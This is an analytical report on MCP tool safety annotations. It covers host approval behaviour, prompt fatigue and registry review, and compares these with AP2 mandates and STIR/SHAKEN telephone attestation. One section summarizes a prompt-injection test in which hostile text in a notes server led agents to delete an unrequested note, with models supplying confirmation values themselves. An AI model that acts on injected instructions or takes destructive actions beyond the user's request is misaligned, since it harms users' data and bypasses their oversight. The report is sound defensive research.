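In April 2026, supporters formed an interest group to consider the proposals together, with Morrow and Reichel as facilitators. Model Context Protocol's *Tool Annotations Charter* lists all three proposals as drafts and limits the group to making recommendations. SEP-1862 had gone more than two months without a sponsor, which it needed to become a draft. An automated message later noted that the sponsor had been inactive for 18 days.

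None of the three proposals has since been accepted. The July 2026 specification did not change tool annotations, and the Model Context Protocol index of accepted and final proposals, with entries up to October, includes none of the three. In August, *The New MCP Roadmap* (Soria Parra and Delimarsky, 2026) listed five priorities, including agent identity and better messaging for long tasks, but not tool annotations.

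The roadmap version updated on November 16 (Model Context Protocol, 2026) has an item called "primitive annotations", but it concerns labels for a piece of content's audience and importance, not tool hints. Most developers haven't adopted those labels, and the maintainers are considering dropping them if they prove useless. They could also consider dropping tool hints if hosts continue to ignore them.

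The next specification is due on March 30, 2027, and a proposal must be final and merged by about mid-January to be included. Older proposals remain valid, but before their next formal review they need a place in the review queue and sponsorship from a working group or the core maintainers. The maintainers warn that proposals outside the priority areas face a longer wait and a higher bar. A proposal that isn't ready moves to a later release under the new schedule of two releases a year, which the Model Context Protocol blog announced in November. None of the three proposals therefore seems likely to be in the March release.

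SEP-2484, now in force, also requires any proposal that changes the standard to have conformance tests before it can become final. For SEP-1913, a test could check that a server sends the sensitivity field in the right format and that a session's marks never fall, but not whether a payroll record marked "low" actually has low sensitivity.

### A trip that goes wrong although every call succeeds

Even accurate annotations describe only one call at a time. *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail* (Trofimov and Novikov, 2026) gives the example of an agent that books a trip on a budget of €1,500. To save time, it books a €900 flight and a €700 hotel at the same time. Both bookings succeed, but together they exceed the budget by €100. The agent abandons the trip and cancels the hotel, but the flight is non-refundable, so the traveler loses €900.

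Trofimov and Novikov call this *uncompensated residue*, an effect that an abandoned task leaves behind and nobody has undone. It is one of eight anomalies they catalog. Three occur when an agent can't tell whether an action took place, three come from the order and structure of a task, and two come from other agents or people acting at the same time.

A *duplicated effect* occurs when an agent pays an invoice, receives no confirmation and pays again. If the agent instead requests a refund without knowing whether the payment went through, the result may be an *orphaned compensation*, a refund for a payment that never happened. If it assumes that the payment succeeded, the invoice may remain unpaid. The agent can avoid these mistakes by waiting, but then it may never finish the task.

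An agent can tell from `idempotentHint: false` that repeating a payment call could pay twice, but not what happened the first time. To find out, it needs the server to provide a way to look up the payment's status or to accept an *idempotency key*. The key is a label for the intended payment that stays the same when the agent tries again, so the server can recognize the repeat and return the original result. A tool can include such a key among its inputs, but MCP has no standard annotation for it, so an agent has to learn how each tool handles retries.

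Trofimov and Novikov worked out what an agent would need from its tools to rule out each anomaly. The four hints partly cover the first requirement, recognizing repeated requests, but none of the other seven. MCP's tasks, which give the agent a handle for checking on a long-running job, help with lost confirmations. But the handle can get lost on the way to the agent, and canceling a task doesn't undo what it has already done.

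This analysis examines the vocabulary, so it doesn't show how often agents lose money this way. Many payment services already prevent duplicates internally, but an agent that relies on annotations can't know this. The result also fits the maintainers' distinction between hints and contracts. A promise such as "This booking is refundable until Friday" is useful only if the vendor has to honor it, and a true-or-false hint is poorly suited to expressing one.

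The trip problem can be solved without a new field. If the travel companies offer read-only tools that quote prices, the agent can collect both quotes and find that they total €1,600 before it spends anything. Temporary holds that expire automatically would also work if both companies offer them.

### Signed payment mandates and agent cards

The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), which Google introduced in September 2025, lets the payee check a spending limit. It uses *mandates*, which are digitally signed records of what a user has authorized. In the original design, a user who is present signs a cart mandate listing the exact items and price. A user who wants the agent to buy something later signs an intent mandate with conditions, such as a maximum price. A payment mandate shows the bank or card network that an agent took part.

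Unlike an MCP annotation, a mandate comes from the person whose money is at stake, and the seller can verify the signature before accepting the order. An agent that has read hostile instructions can't raise the limit, because changing the mandate would invalidate the signature. If the seller refuses any order that exceeds the mandate, the limit holds regardless of what the agent decides. Sellers have a good reason to check, since they may have to return the money if the customer disputes the charge.

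A mandate is still only an attestation. It proves that the user agreed to certain terms, but not that the agent chose a good hotel within them. It also might not have prevented the failed trip. If the traveler had signed a limit of €1,500, the airline would have seen a €900 charge and the hotel a €700 charge, each within the limit. Only a party that saw both payments, such as the traveler's bank, could have added them up and refused the second.

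Developers also publish descriptions of whole agents. Agent2Agent (A2A), a protocol that Google introduced in April 2025 and later gave to the Linux Foundation, calls these *agent cards*. A card includes the agent's name, provider, network address, login methods and accepted formats, and whether it can send results as it produces them. It also lists the agent's skills, each with a description, tags and sample requests. A travel-booking agent's card can list flight booking as a skill, but it has no standard field for whether bookings are refundable or how much the agent may spend. The provider can sign the card, which proves who published it but not that the description is accurate.

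A2A has a stronger way to introduce new fields than MCP's `_meta`. A card can list extensions, and its publisher can mark one as required, so that a client must support it to work with the agent. AP2 connects to A2A as an extension. A group of vendors could publish a safety vocabulary in the same way. If they marked it as required, a client that didn't understand it would have to stop instead of ignoring the fields. The vendors would lose some customers at first, which is a reason to expect that few of them would do this.

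## What tool vendors declare and what agent applications do with it

MCP's annotations are optional for both vendors and hosts, and in 2026 several teams measured what each does with them. Many tools carry no annotations, and most open-source hosts will run a tool marked as destructive without asking for approval.

### How many tools have annotations

Two studies of the official MCP registry, the public list of servers, seem to contradict each other. *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains* (Afsar, 2026) found that 58.8% of tools had no annotations, while Trofimov and Novikov found that 74.0% had at least one.

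Afsar drew 400 servers at random from 7,258 that run on the user's own computer and come from npm, a public library of JavaScript packages, and launched each one once without supplying login details or repairing anything. Only 195 started, and together they offered 2,766 tools. Of the servers with any tools, 72 annotated every tool and 122 annotated none, so developers seem to decide about annotations once for a whole server, or never think about them. An earlier run of the study found four servers that annotated only some of their tools, so such servers exist but are rare. Every tool had a valid definition of its inputs, which MCP requires, so the developers weren't careless about the format in general.

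Trofimov and Novikov looked at remote servers, which run on the vendor's machines. In July 2026 they asked 9,234 of them for their tool lists, and 4,838 replied with a total of 98,291 tools. A single publisher supplied 45.0% of these tools and had filled in all four hints on every one. Leaving that publisher out changes the picture:

| | Afsar | Trofimov and Novikov | The same, without the largest publisher |
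|---|---|---|---|
| Type of server | Local | Remote | Remote |
| Servers that responded | 195 | 4,838 | 3,564 |
| Tools | 2,766 | 98,291 | 54,064 |
| Tools with no annotations | 58.8% | 26.0% | 47.2% |

The publisher accounts for about two-thirds of the gap between the studies. The rest may come from the difference between local and remote servers. For example, companies that host a remote service may be more eager to get into directories that require annotations, but neither study tested this. Both samples also miss many servers. Afsar's method could reach only 30.7% of the servers in the registry, and nearly half of the remote servers never returned a tool list.

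Well-known servers don't reliably annotate more of their tools. Afsar found annotations on 58.5% of tools in a hand-picked set of reference and popular servers, a higher share than in the random sample. But Shi, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions*, found them on only 325 of 1,856 tools (18%) from 100 popular GitHub projects. Their data may be several months older than Afsar's.

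A filled-in field also doesn't show that anyone thought about its value. In Trofimov and Novikov's data, 39.9% of tools had the same combination of values: read-only, non-destructive, idempotent and open-world. Without the largest publisher, the figure is 7.3%, which implies that roughly four-fifths of that publisher's tools use the combination. Those values could be accurate if the tools only look things up, but we can't tell from the labels alone.

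`destructiveHint` is the least informative of the four. Vendors set it on 65.8% of tools, but mostly on tools they also marked read-only, where it has no meaning. They declared a destructive operation for only 3.1% of tools, and this figure hardly changes when the largest publisher is excluded.

### Whether the declarations are true

Nobody seems to have measured how often the annotations are accurate. Trofimov and Novikov never called a tool, so they recorded only what vendors declared.

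The closest large study, *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), instead tested whether tools' plain-language descriptions matched their code. The team extracted 19,200 tools from 2,214 Python servers. For the 17,030 tools with usable descriptions, their software collected each tool's code and the functions it called, up to three levels down. It then gave the code and the description to a Claude model and asked both whether they matched and whether they didn't, because models lean toward the answer that a question suggests. If the two answers conflicted, the software asked the model to weigh both arguments and decide.

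The method found mismatches in 1,907 tools, or 11.2% of those with usable descriptions, and 35% of servers had at least one. A manual check of 400 results found eight false alarms among 200 reported mismatches and five missed mismatches among 200 tools that had passed. Applied to the whole sample, these error rates suggest that about 13% of tools have mismatches. This estimate is higher than 11.2% because far more tools passed than failed, so missed mismatches would outnumber false alarms.

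Many of the mismatches were harmless exaggerations. In the most common type, at 35.4%, the description listed a function the code didn't have. In about a quarter of the mismatches, the description left out side effects. For example, one tool was described as converting a "local PDF file" but uploaded the file to an outside service. The most troubling example was a trading tool whose description said the user would have to approve each order. The code submitted orders directly, so a model relying on the description would wrongly treat user approval as a check on its mistakes.

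Much of this is probably neglect, such as when a developer changes the code and forgets to update the description. But vendors also gain from an attractive description, much as websites gained from favorable P3P codes. In *From Docs to Descriptions*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) made servers with the same function compete to be chosen by a model. A server whose description met their quality standard won 72% of the time, against a baseline of 20%. The model couldn't see the code, so a well-written false description might have done just as well.

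These error rates don't show how accurate annotations are. A paragraph of text can be wrong in more ways than a true-or-false field, but a developer can copy true-or-false values from another project without reading them.

*When Neither Side Confirms* (Yao, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a study of how servers and hosts handle destructive tools, provides the closest thing to an accuracy figure as a by-product. Among the destructive tools that the study's software flagged, an estimated 5.4% were declared read-only or non-destructive and had no confirmation step of their own. Including the destructive tools that the software missed raised the figure to at least 10.6%.

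Not all of these declarations are false. Yao and colleagues counted sending a message or moving money as destructive, but MCP defines the term more narrowly, so a vendor could honestly mark a tool that sends email as non-destructive. The figure also doesn't measure the opposite error, marking a harmless tool as destructive.

Missing labels are probably a bigger problem than false ones. Yao and colleagues listed every tool in 40 projects and found that 319 of 1,519 (21%) were destructive by their definition. In Trofimov and Novikov's census, 3.1% of tools were labeled destructive. The two studies covered different servers, but the gap is wide enough to suggest that most destructive tools aren't labeled as such.

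### What happens before a destructive call

A user may be able to stop a call at two points. The host can prompt the user before it forwards the call. The server can also request the user's input through a feature called *elicitation*, in which it sends a structured question to the host, which shows it to the user and returns the answer. If the host doesn't support elicitation, the server has to go ahead or refuse without that answer, and the MCP specification doesn't define which it should do.

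To see what servers do, Yao and colleagues took 1,000 software projects from the official registry, made up of the 200 most popular and 800 chosen at random. Two language models classified 366 possibly destructive tools from the source code, and a third settled their disagreements. They judged 269 to be destructive. Two people independently classified the confirmation steps of 60 tools and agreed with the models on 58. The team also corrected for destructive tools that its software had overlooked, which gave these estimates:

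| What the server does before a destructive action | Share of destructive tools |
|---|---|
| Nothing, and the tool has no destructive annotation | 70% |
| Nothing beyond marking the tool as destructive | 20% |
| Requires a confirmation that the model can supply itself | 8.9% |
| Asks the user, but goes ahead if the host can't relay the question | 0.2% |
| Refuses unless a person has answered | 0.5% |

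Together, the first two rows make up the 90% of destructive tools that have no server-side confirmation (95% confidence interval 82% to 95%). The split between the rows is much less certain than the total.

Even servers that use elicitation often don't require the user to answer. The team found 168 tools that prompt the user by default. If the host can't relay the prompt, 30 of them run anyway, 100 accept a confirmation value that the model can fill in, and only 38 don't run.

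Some developers deliberately leave confirmation to the host. A server for the mapping program QGIS skips its own confirmation by default "because MCP clients gate destructive tool calls themselves". But Yao and colleagues found no approval step in the default settings of 32 of the 41 popular open-source hosts they studied. These were 16 of the 25 finished applications, including Cline, LibreChat and n8n, and all 16 software development kits (SDKs), which programmers use to build their own agents.

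Marking a tool as destructive had no effect on 39 of the 41 hosts. Seven of these ask the user before ordinary calls anyway, and the other 32 run the tool without asking. The exceptions are Codex CLI, OpenAI's command-line coding agent, which decides from the annotations, and Qwen Code, which has a language model judge each call. Hosts do sometimes act on hints that a tool is safe. VS Code, for instance, skips its prompt for tools marked read-only. Annotations therefore remove prompts more often than they add them, so vendors gain by marking a tool harmless.

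These results cover default settings, which users and developers can change. The SDKs are also toolkits for building products, and 12 of the 16 let a programmer add an approval step. But a broader study found a similar pattern. *An Empirical Study of Model Context Protocol Applications* (Majeed, Mahmoud and Nadi, 2026) used a language model to classify the code of 1,723 applications on GitHub. Only 37.2% had a step that held a call until the user agreed, while 77.2% let the user switch servers or tools on and off in advance. One in five had neither control. Switching tools on and off is a coarse limit, because an enabled tool then runs whenever the model calls it.

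Yao and colleagues also tested what can happen without an approval step. They connected agents built with four SDKs to a small server that stored notes. The user asked the agent to delete one note, but the server's data contained hostile text meant to make it delete another. Of five low-cost models, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash never deleted the second note. The other four deleted it in 479 of 960 runs in total, from 10 of 240 for Gemma 4 to 215 of 240 for GPT-4o-mini.

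All 180 attempted deletions succeeded when the server's only protection was the destructive annotation. Requiring a confirmation value added little protection because the models supplied it themselves, and 299 of 344 attempts still succeeded.

Stronger models resist hostile text better, but their resistance still varies. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a test, using different attacks, that the company commissioned from Trajectory Labs. With all approval steps off, the attacks succeeded 0.09% of the time on average against Anthropic's latest models and 19.03% of the time against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

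### What following the cautious default would change

Yao and colleagues calculated what would happen if hosts followed MCP's cautious default and treated tools without annotations as destructive.

The researchers paired each of the 269 destructive tools with each of the 25 applications and asked whether a person would have to approve the call under default settings. Sixteen of the applications have no approval step, which puts 64% of pairs at risk. In about 3% of all pairs, the application has no approval step but the server itself asks the user or refuses to act. In the remaining 60.7%, the destructive tool runs without approval.

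If every application asked for approval before running any tool that its vendor hadn't marked read-only or non-destructive, the applications' own defaults would no longer matter. Destructive tools would run without approval only if their vendors had marked them safe and they had no confirmation step. These are the 5.4% described above. Out of every 1,000 pairs, the number without approval would fall from 607 to 54.

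The cost is more interruptions. Some of the tools that had looked destructive to the team's software turned out to be harmless. At present, users have to approve these in 32.5% of pairs, and under the cautious default this would rise to 82.6%, because most of their vendors haven't marked them as safe. The team compared this rule with two alternatives:

| Change | Destructive tool runs without approval | Server refuses to run a destructive tool | User has to approve a harmless tool |
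|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60.7% | 0.7% | 32.5% |
| Every host supports elicitation | 56.7% | 0.0% | 35.2% |
| Every host asks unless the tool is marked safe | 5.4% | 0.7% | 82.6% |
| Every server refuses if it can't ask the user | 0.0% | 71.0% | 32.5% |

Universal support for elicitation would achieve little because so few servers use it. Making servers refuse would prevent every unapproved call but would also make most destructive tools unusable, since most hosts can't relay the server's question to the user. Servers would also sometimes refuse calls that the user had already approved in the host, because they can't detect that approval. Yao and colleagues suggest that a host could declare to the server that it obtains approval, so that servers would refuse only when the user hadn't been asked. That declaration would be a new self-declared safety field, filled in by the host.

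The percentages count combinations of tools and applications, not actual calls, so they can't predict how many prompts a user would see in a day. The last column covers only harmless tools that looked suspicious, but the rule would also apply to ordinary lookups. If Afsar's sample is typical, users of local servers would have to approve calls to more than half of their tools.

### Prompt fatigue

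An approval step protects people only if they read the prompt, and Yao and colleagues didn't measure whether they do. Anthropic tested this for its coding agent, Claude Code. It hired 1,053 testers who knew they were in a coding study but not which behavior was being measured. During each session, one approval prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it. The rejection rate fell from about 17% early in the session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

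Anthropic had a commercial interest in this result, since it used the study to justify replacing most prompts with an automated check. The testers had none of their own files to lose in the test environment, so they may have been less careful than usual. Still, the decline over a session is hard to explain except by fatigue or habit.

Real users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts, but this is weaker evidence because most of the commands are presumably fine. It is more telling that 62% of users have at some point turned the prompts off or chosen "don't ask again" for shell commands, which can do almost anything on a computer.

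Independent work also finds that people stop paying attention. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyzes 290 reports of agents damaging files. In 80 of them, the user had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the approval prompt gave too little information for the user to make a real decision. For example, a prompt to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it authorizes whatever the script contains. Because the reports cover only cases where something went wrong, they can't show how often prompts prevent harm. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that repeated approval may come from habit, fatigue or the need to keep working rather than from growing trust.

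This greatly weakens the case for asking users to approve everything. Following the cautious default would add an approval step to 553 of every 1,000 pairs of destructive tools and applications. If users noticed unwanted actions only as often as Anthropic's testers did, they would stop the unwanted action in about 75 of those pairs. The comparison is rough because the testers reviewed shell commands, not MCP calls, but the extra prompts for harmless tools would probably make users even less attentive.

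Fewer and more informative prompts should work better. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it presents for approval, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. The two rates aren't strictly comparable, because a plan contains more to disagree with, but the difference suggests that people read plans. *Let the Agent Do It?* recommends that prompts show whether the user could recover from an action, and warn more strongly about actions that are hard to undo. No current MCP annotation supplies that information.

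Anthropic's alternative is to have software make most of the decisions. In its "auto mode", a separate model checks each action and blocks those that look destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's environment. Auto mode has been the default for new Claude Code sessions on several plans since August 2026. It also checks some facts itself, such as whether the agent is about to upload code to a public destination. Information that the host gathers about the actual call is harder to fake than a vendor's label. In the study, auto mode blocked 89% of the dangerous commands that testers saw, but Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes themselves.

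### Registry review

Hosts would prompt users about harmless tools less often if more vendors annotated those tools and hosts could rely on the annotations. Whoever lists a server could help by checking its annotations first.

The official MCP registry doesn't appear to do this. 150 of the 400 servers in Afsar's sample never started, so a listing there doesn't even indicate that the software runs.

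The directories run by AI companies are stricter. Anthropic requires every tool in its directory to have a title and whichever of `readOnlyHint` and `destructiveHint` applies. According to Anthropic's *What is MCP?*, missing annotations account for 30% of rejections. Vendors therefore have a strong incentive to fill in the fields, but they can avoid missing values by copying a template.

OpenAI also requires the labels to be correct, and lists incorrect or missing ones as a common reason for rejection. Its reviewers seem to compare the labels with what a tool does, at least sometimes. *Clarification needed on rejection feedback*, a developer's post on OpenAI's forum, quotes a rejection notice saying that one or more annotations "do not appear to match the tool's behavior" and asking for a justification of each value. Neither company seems to have published how many wrong labels its reviewers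 find or miss.

Stacklok, which sells software for managing MCP servers, proposes that registries inspect the source code. A reviewer could confirm that a tool marked read-only never writes anything outside itself, or that a closed-world tool never contacts an outside address. The proposal suits Stacklok's business, but it is technically plausible. Shi and colleagues, who also want registries to reject clear mismatches, checked thousands of descriptions against code with few false alarms. Checking two or three true-or-false fields should be easier than checking free text.

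Source code isn't always available, however. By August 2026, half of the servers in the official registry were remote only, according to Afsar's census. A reviewer can call a remote server's tools and watch the results, but a test account won't reveal everything the server does with the data.

Reviews also go out of date. *Same Name, Different Server* (2026), a census of 21,643 MCP servers, found that half of those with more than one version had changed what they advertised, two in five of them silently. Another 370 had moved to a different host address under the same name. The registry keeps no version history of tool definitions, so a host can't check whether the tool it is about to call is the one somebody reviewed. A directory could store a copy of each approved tool list and require a new review whenever the list changed. This would catch a new tool or an altered annotation, but not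 a change to a remote server's code that left the list the same.

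## Safety fields required by law: caller attestation and product rules

An AI company can remove a tool with false annotations from its directory, but it can't fine the vendor. US phone companies face stronger consequences for false statements about calls. Since 2021, the US telephone regulator, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), has required them to sign a statement about the caller's number when they put a call onto an internet-based network, though it gave some companies extensions. A company that signs false statements can be fined or lose its right to sign.

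### How a phone company vouches for a number

Callers can make a phone display a number that isn't theirs, which is called spoofing. Some spoofing is legitimate, as when a business shows its main number on every outgoing call, but scammers use it to pass as a bank or a government office. STIR/SHAKEN is meant to expose these scammers. An IETF working group wrote the protocols (STIR), and the telecommunications standards body ATIS worked with the SIP Forum on how carriers should use them (SHAKEN).

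The *originating provider*, the phone company that puts the call onto the network, adds a signed record to the message that sets up the call. According to the FCC's *Call Authentication Trust Anchor* (2026), the record contains the provider's name, the caller's number and one of three attestation levels:

| Level | What the signing provider claims | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A (full) | It originated the call, knows the customer and has verified the customer's link to the number | A clinic calls from a number that its own phone company assigned |
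| B (partial) | It originated the call and knows the customer, but hasn't verified the link to the number | The clinic uses a number from a different company |
| C (gateway) | It has no relationship with the caller | A call arrives from a foreign network |

The receiving provider checks the signature with a public key. It can then feed the attestation level into the software that decides whether to block the call or label it as likely spam. The law requires the level, but it is a hint because the receiving provider decides how much weight to give it.

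To sign calls, a provider needs a certificate from one of 11 approved issuers. It also needs authorization under rules set by the Secure Telephone Identity Governance Authority (STI-GA), an industry body that can revoke the authorization.

The levels leave a lot to the signer's judgment. ATIS's standard lets each provider decide what counts as a customer's legitimate right to use a number. The rules for level C also conflict. The standard allows an originating provider to use C if it can't meet the criteria for A or B, but STI-GA's guidance lists a C from an originating provider as an example of improper attestation.

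The FCC (2020) first proposed to require the system if the major providers didn't adopt it voluntarily by the end of 2019. Congress then passed the TRACED Act, which directed the FCC to impose the requirement within 18 months. The requirement applies only to internet-based networks, because older telephone equipment can't carry the signed record.

### The robocalls that imitated President Biden

On January 21, 2024, two days before New Hampshire's Democratic presidential primary, thousands of potential voters received a recorded call that imitated President Biden's voice and told them not to vote. Steve Kramer, who was behind the calls, made the recording with an acquaintance's help, publicly available software and $150, according to a statement published by the FCC (2024). Caller ID showed the number of a New Hampshire political operative who had no connection with Kramer.

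Lingo Telecom, which originated many of the calls, signed 3,978 of them at level A. The calls had reached Lingo through Life Corporation. Mondaq reports that Lingo relied on Life Corporation's general certification that the displayed numbers were legitimate, and didn't independently check whether Life Corporation's customers could use them. According to the FCC (2024), the false level made other providers less likely to detect the spoofing.

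The FCC proposed a $2 million fine in May 2024 and settled with Lingo that August for $1 million, or about $250 per mislabeled call. RCR Wireless' *Settlement includes “historic” compliance plan, FCC says* (2024) reports the amount and quotes the FCC's announcement. Lingo also agreed to several conditions:

- It may use level A only if it supplied the number to the caller itself, according to Telecompetitor.
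- It must verify the identity and line of business of each customer and upstream provider against independent records, according to Mintz (2024).
- It must appoint a compliance officer and write a manual on the signing rules.

The first condition makes Lingo's A-level attestations much easier to check. An investigator can compare the number on a call with Lingo's record of the numbers it assigned, without having to judge whether Lingo's verification was good enough.

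The FCC had less success with Kramer. It fined him $6 million in September 2024 and that December referred the case to the Justice Department, as it does when someone fails to pay. According to the FCC's *Report to Congress on Robocalls* (2025), neither the agency nor the Attorney General collected any penalties in 2024 under the section of the law on illegal robocalls and spoofing. Lingo's settlement came under the separate rules on signing.

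Lingo was easier to hold to account because it needed a filing in an FCC database to stay in business as a phone company. Other providers may not accept calls from a company without one. The signature also tied Lingo's name to a specific false statement, so the FCC could penalize Lingo for that statement without proving that the company knew about the fake recording.

### How many unwanted calls carry an A

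The most detailed figures come from companies that also sell products against robocalls. TransNexus, one of these companies, collects data from hundreds of phone companies that use its software. Its *STIR/SHAKEN statistics from August 2026* (2026) reports that 54.8% of calls arrived with a signature, the highest share TransNexus had seen. It identified 1.6% of calls signed at level A as robocalls, compared with 3.8% at level B and 7.8% at level C.

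The level carries some information, since a C-level call was almost five times as likely to be a robocall as an A-level call. But A-level calls are about four times as common as C-level calls. Multiplying each level's share of calls by its robocall rate suggests that about four in ten signed robocalls carried an A. Among the ten providers with the highest share of robocalls, 71% of all signed calls carried an A.

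Numeracle, which sells caller verification, told the FCC that 48% of illegal calls carry an A attestation. Those attestations can be accurate, because an A covers only the link between the caller and the number, not the caller's honesty. For example, a scammer who rents a number under a real name has a right to use that number.

Calls from invalid numbers are a better test because nobody can have a right to use one. Transaction Network Services (TNS), a call analytics company, reported that in the first half of 2025, certain top carriers gave an A to around 8% of their calls from invalid numbers, while smaller carriers did so for 57% of theirs. The American Bankers Association examined 12,900 calls that illegally displayed the numbers of 47 large banks, retailers and healthcare providers. More than half had an A or B, but the two levels shouldn't be combined here, because a provider that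 signs at level B makes no claim about the caller's right to the number.

The Industry Traceback Group, which traces suspected illegal calls under FCC oversight, provides more official data. TransNexus' *ITG traceback observations in 2025* summarizes it:

- In 65% of traces, the originating provider had signed the call.
- About 75 traces involved a spoofed number with an A. In a further observation, the group counted about 45 spoofed A-level calls from hacked calling platforms.
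- In about 1,000 traces, a company further along the route had signed at level A or B, although only the originating provider may use those levels.
- A few providers signed with certificates that had already been revoked.

The group traces only suspicious calls, and only a sample of those, so these counts can't show how common false attestations are overall.

Many calls still have no signature. According to TNS (2026), the seven largest carriers sign about 85% of the traffic they exchange with other carriers, but smaller carriers sign only about 20%. Signatures also disappear when a call passes through older equipment. In TransNexus' *Comments on STIR/SHAKEN efficacy*, a summary of comments sent to the FCC, eight commenters mentioned this problem and five complained about improper A-level attestations.

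### A name is useful only if someone acts on it

A small number of companies seem to carry most of the illegal traffic. ZipDX, a phone company whose chief executive campaigns against robocalls, found that 25 carriers accounted for 80% of the illegal calls it analyzed, while the FCC's database lists more than 10,000 providers. Signatures should help regulators find these companies, and they give other carriers a reason to stop doing business with them.

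Carriers don't always use this information. The National Consumer Law Center told the FCC that repeated traces had identified one provider, SK Teleco, as a source of scam calls, yet the companies that received its traffic kept passing the calls on. Numeracle blames a conflict of interest, since carriers earn money from call volume, regardless of the quality of the calls.

A banned operator may also be able to return under another name. An average of more than 30 previously unseen providers appeared in traces each month in 2025, and some filings in the FCC's database used stolen company identities. STI-GA (2026) reports that it removed many authorized providers in 2025 after FCC orders but also added many.

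According to ZipDX, some providers overstate the attestation level to make their calls look trustworthy, and others understate it to attract less scrutiny. Even an accurate low level can hurt people. Convo, which provides video relay calls for deaf people, fears that carriers will block its users' calls because they may carry a C attestation.

### Stricter rules in 2025 and 2026

The first recent change comes from the FCC's *Call Authentication Trust Anchor* (2025), in effect since September 18, 2025. A provider may hire another company to sign its calls, but it must choose the attestation level itself and have the calls signed with its own certificate, so a false attestation can no longer appear under the contractor's name.

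In May 2026, the FCC proposed a much broader set of rules:

- It would write the three levels and their criteria into its own regulations.
- A customer's general promise to use only legitimate numbers, like the one Lingo accepted, would no longer justify an A.
- Providers could not deliberately sign too high or too low, or sell a better level as part of a package.
- Providers would have to collect and verify ownership, financial and business information about the companies that send them calls.
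- Providers could not accept unsigned calls over internet-based networks.

Under the last proposal, a missing signature would stop the call, which is a strict, cautious default. The requirements to check upstream companies would take effect at least 12 months after the FCC published a final order.

The FCC also asked whether better attestations would justify forbidding carriers from blocking A-level calls or labeling them as spam. Such a ban would be a mistake because it would make a false A-level attestation far more valuable, much as Internet Explorer's cookie rule did for false P3P codes.

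On November 19, the FCC tightened access to phone numbers. Under the new rules, internet calling providers need national security certifications before they can get numbers directly, according to Telecompaper's *FCC adopts new robocall rules; allows prisons to jam mobile phones*. The vote also barred several Chinese telecom companies from direct access, as Phillips (2026) reported in *Fed up with robocalls?* This limit is enforced, since a provider without access can't hand out numbers, whatever attestation level it would have given the calls.

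### What EU product law requires of machines and devices

No rule like caller attestation exists for locks, ovens or MCP tools, but European product law could introduce one. The EU's Machinery Regulation (2023/1230) replaces a 2006 directive on January 20, 2027. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) explains that an amendment in force since July 27, 2026 moves the technical rules for high-risk AI in machinery from the AI Act into this regulation. The European Commission has until August 2, 2028 to write those rules.

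Those rules concern AI that performs a safety function, such as a camera system that detects people near a machine. An agent that only sends temperature settings to an industrial oven would probably fall outside them. The oven would still need its own protection against overheating.

EU product laws typically set out goals and leave the technical details to *harmonized standards*. The Commission asks a European standards organization for a standard and lists the result in the EU's Official Journal. A manufacturer that follows the standard gets a *presumption of conformity*: authorities assume the product meets the legal requirements the standard covers unless there is evidence that it doesn't. Manufacturers can choose another method but have to show that it is good enough. Until harmonized standards on AI are available under the Machinery Regulation, manufacturers may rely on ones listed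 under the AI Act.

A harmonized standard would be a practical way to introduce a safety field. Suppose a standard for industrial ovens required each oven to publish its maximum temperature over OPC UA. Most manufacturers would probably include the field, even if the law never mentioned it, because leaving it out would mean more paperwork and legal risk. But an outside assessor wouldn't necessarily check the value, since manufacturers may still assess lower-risk machinery themselves (Baker McKenzie, 2025).

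The Cyber Resilience Act, Regulation 2024/2847, covers connected hardware and software sold in the EU, including smart locks and many programs that people install. As adopted in 2024, it requires manufacturers to report actively exploited vulnerabilities from September 11, 2026, and most of its other duties apply from December 11, 2027. Following harmonized standards gives a presumption of conformity under this act too. Its coverage of AI agents is limited because it generally excludes services that run only on a vendor's own computers, as many MCP servers do.

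Neither law requires a product to publish machine-readable information about danger or reversibility. The Machinery Regulation lets manufacturers supply instructions and declarations of conformity digitally, as the certification company Nemko explains, but a document meant for people is enough. The closest requirement is that autonomous mobile machines, such as driverless trucks, must alert a human supervisor to dangerous situations. A VDA 5050 message could carry such an alert, but the law doesn't prescribe a format.

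The Cyber Resilience Act requires one machine-readable document, a list of the software components in a product. Security teams can use it to find products that contain a flawed library, but it wouldn't help an agent decide whether to unlock a door. The act sets fines of up to €5 million or 1% of worldwide turnover for giving misleading information to regulators or assessors, but it has no specific fine for a product that sends misleading information to other machines.

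### US government work on agent standards

The US government has so far preferred voluntary standards for agents. In February 2026, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) launched its AI Agent Standards Initiative. NIST's *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation* lists its three parts: supporting industry-led standards, supporting open-source protocols, and researching the security and identity of agents. The initiative's page, *AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026), describes planned "voluntary guidelines" and evaluations that should help people compare products. Neither page mentions fields for danger, reversibility or permitted limits.

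The NIST center that runs the initiative was then called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. By October its name had changed to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, the name used in NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026).

Much of NIST's published work on agents since then concerns identity. *Back to the Future* (Fisher, 2026) argues that agents need a strong identity foundation, and *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026) followed in October. In November, NIST (2026) published draft terminology for attacks on AI agents and defenses against those attacks, which it hopes later standards will use. Comments on the draft are open until December 18.

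Verifiable identities would give agent protocols part of what STIR/SHAKEN gave telephone networks. If an agent's request to unlock a door carried one, the door's owner could find out afterward which agent sent the request and on whose behalf. But Lingo's case is a warning against assuming that a verified sender is trustworthy.

Voluntary standards can also become hard to avoid. The law firm Pillsbury (2026) advises financial institutions to get involved early, before the standards influence procurement requirements and supervision. If a government agency bought only MCP servers with accurate annotations, many vendors would have to provide accurate annotations even without a new law.

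### The arguments over a mandate

The debate about telephone calls offers the best-developed arguments, and most of them carry over to agents.

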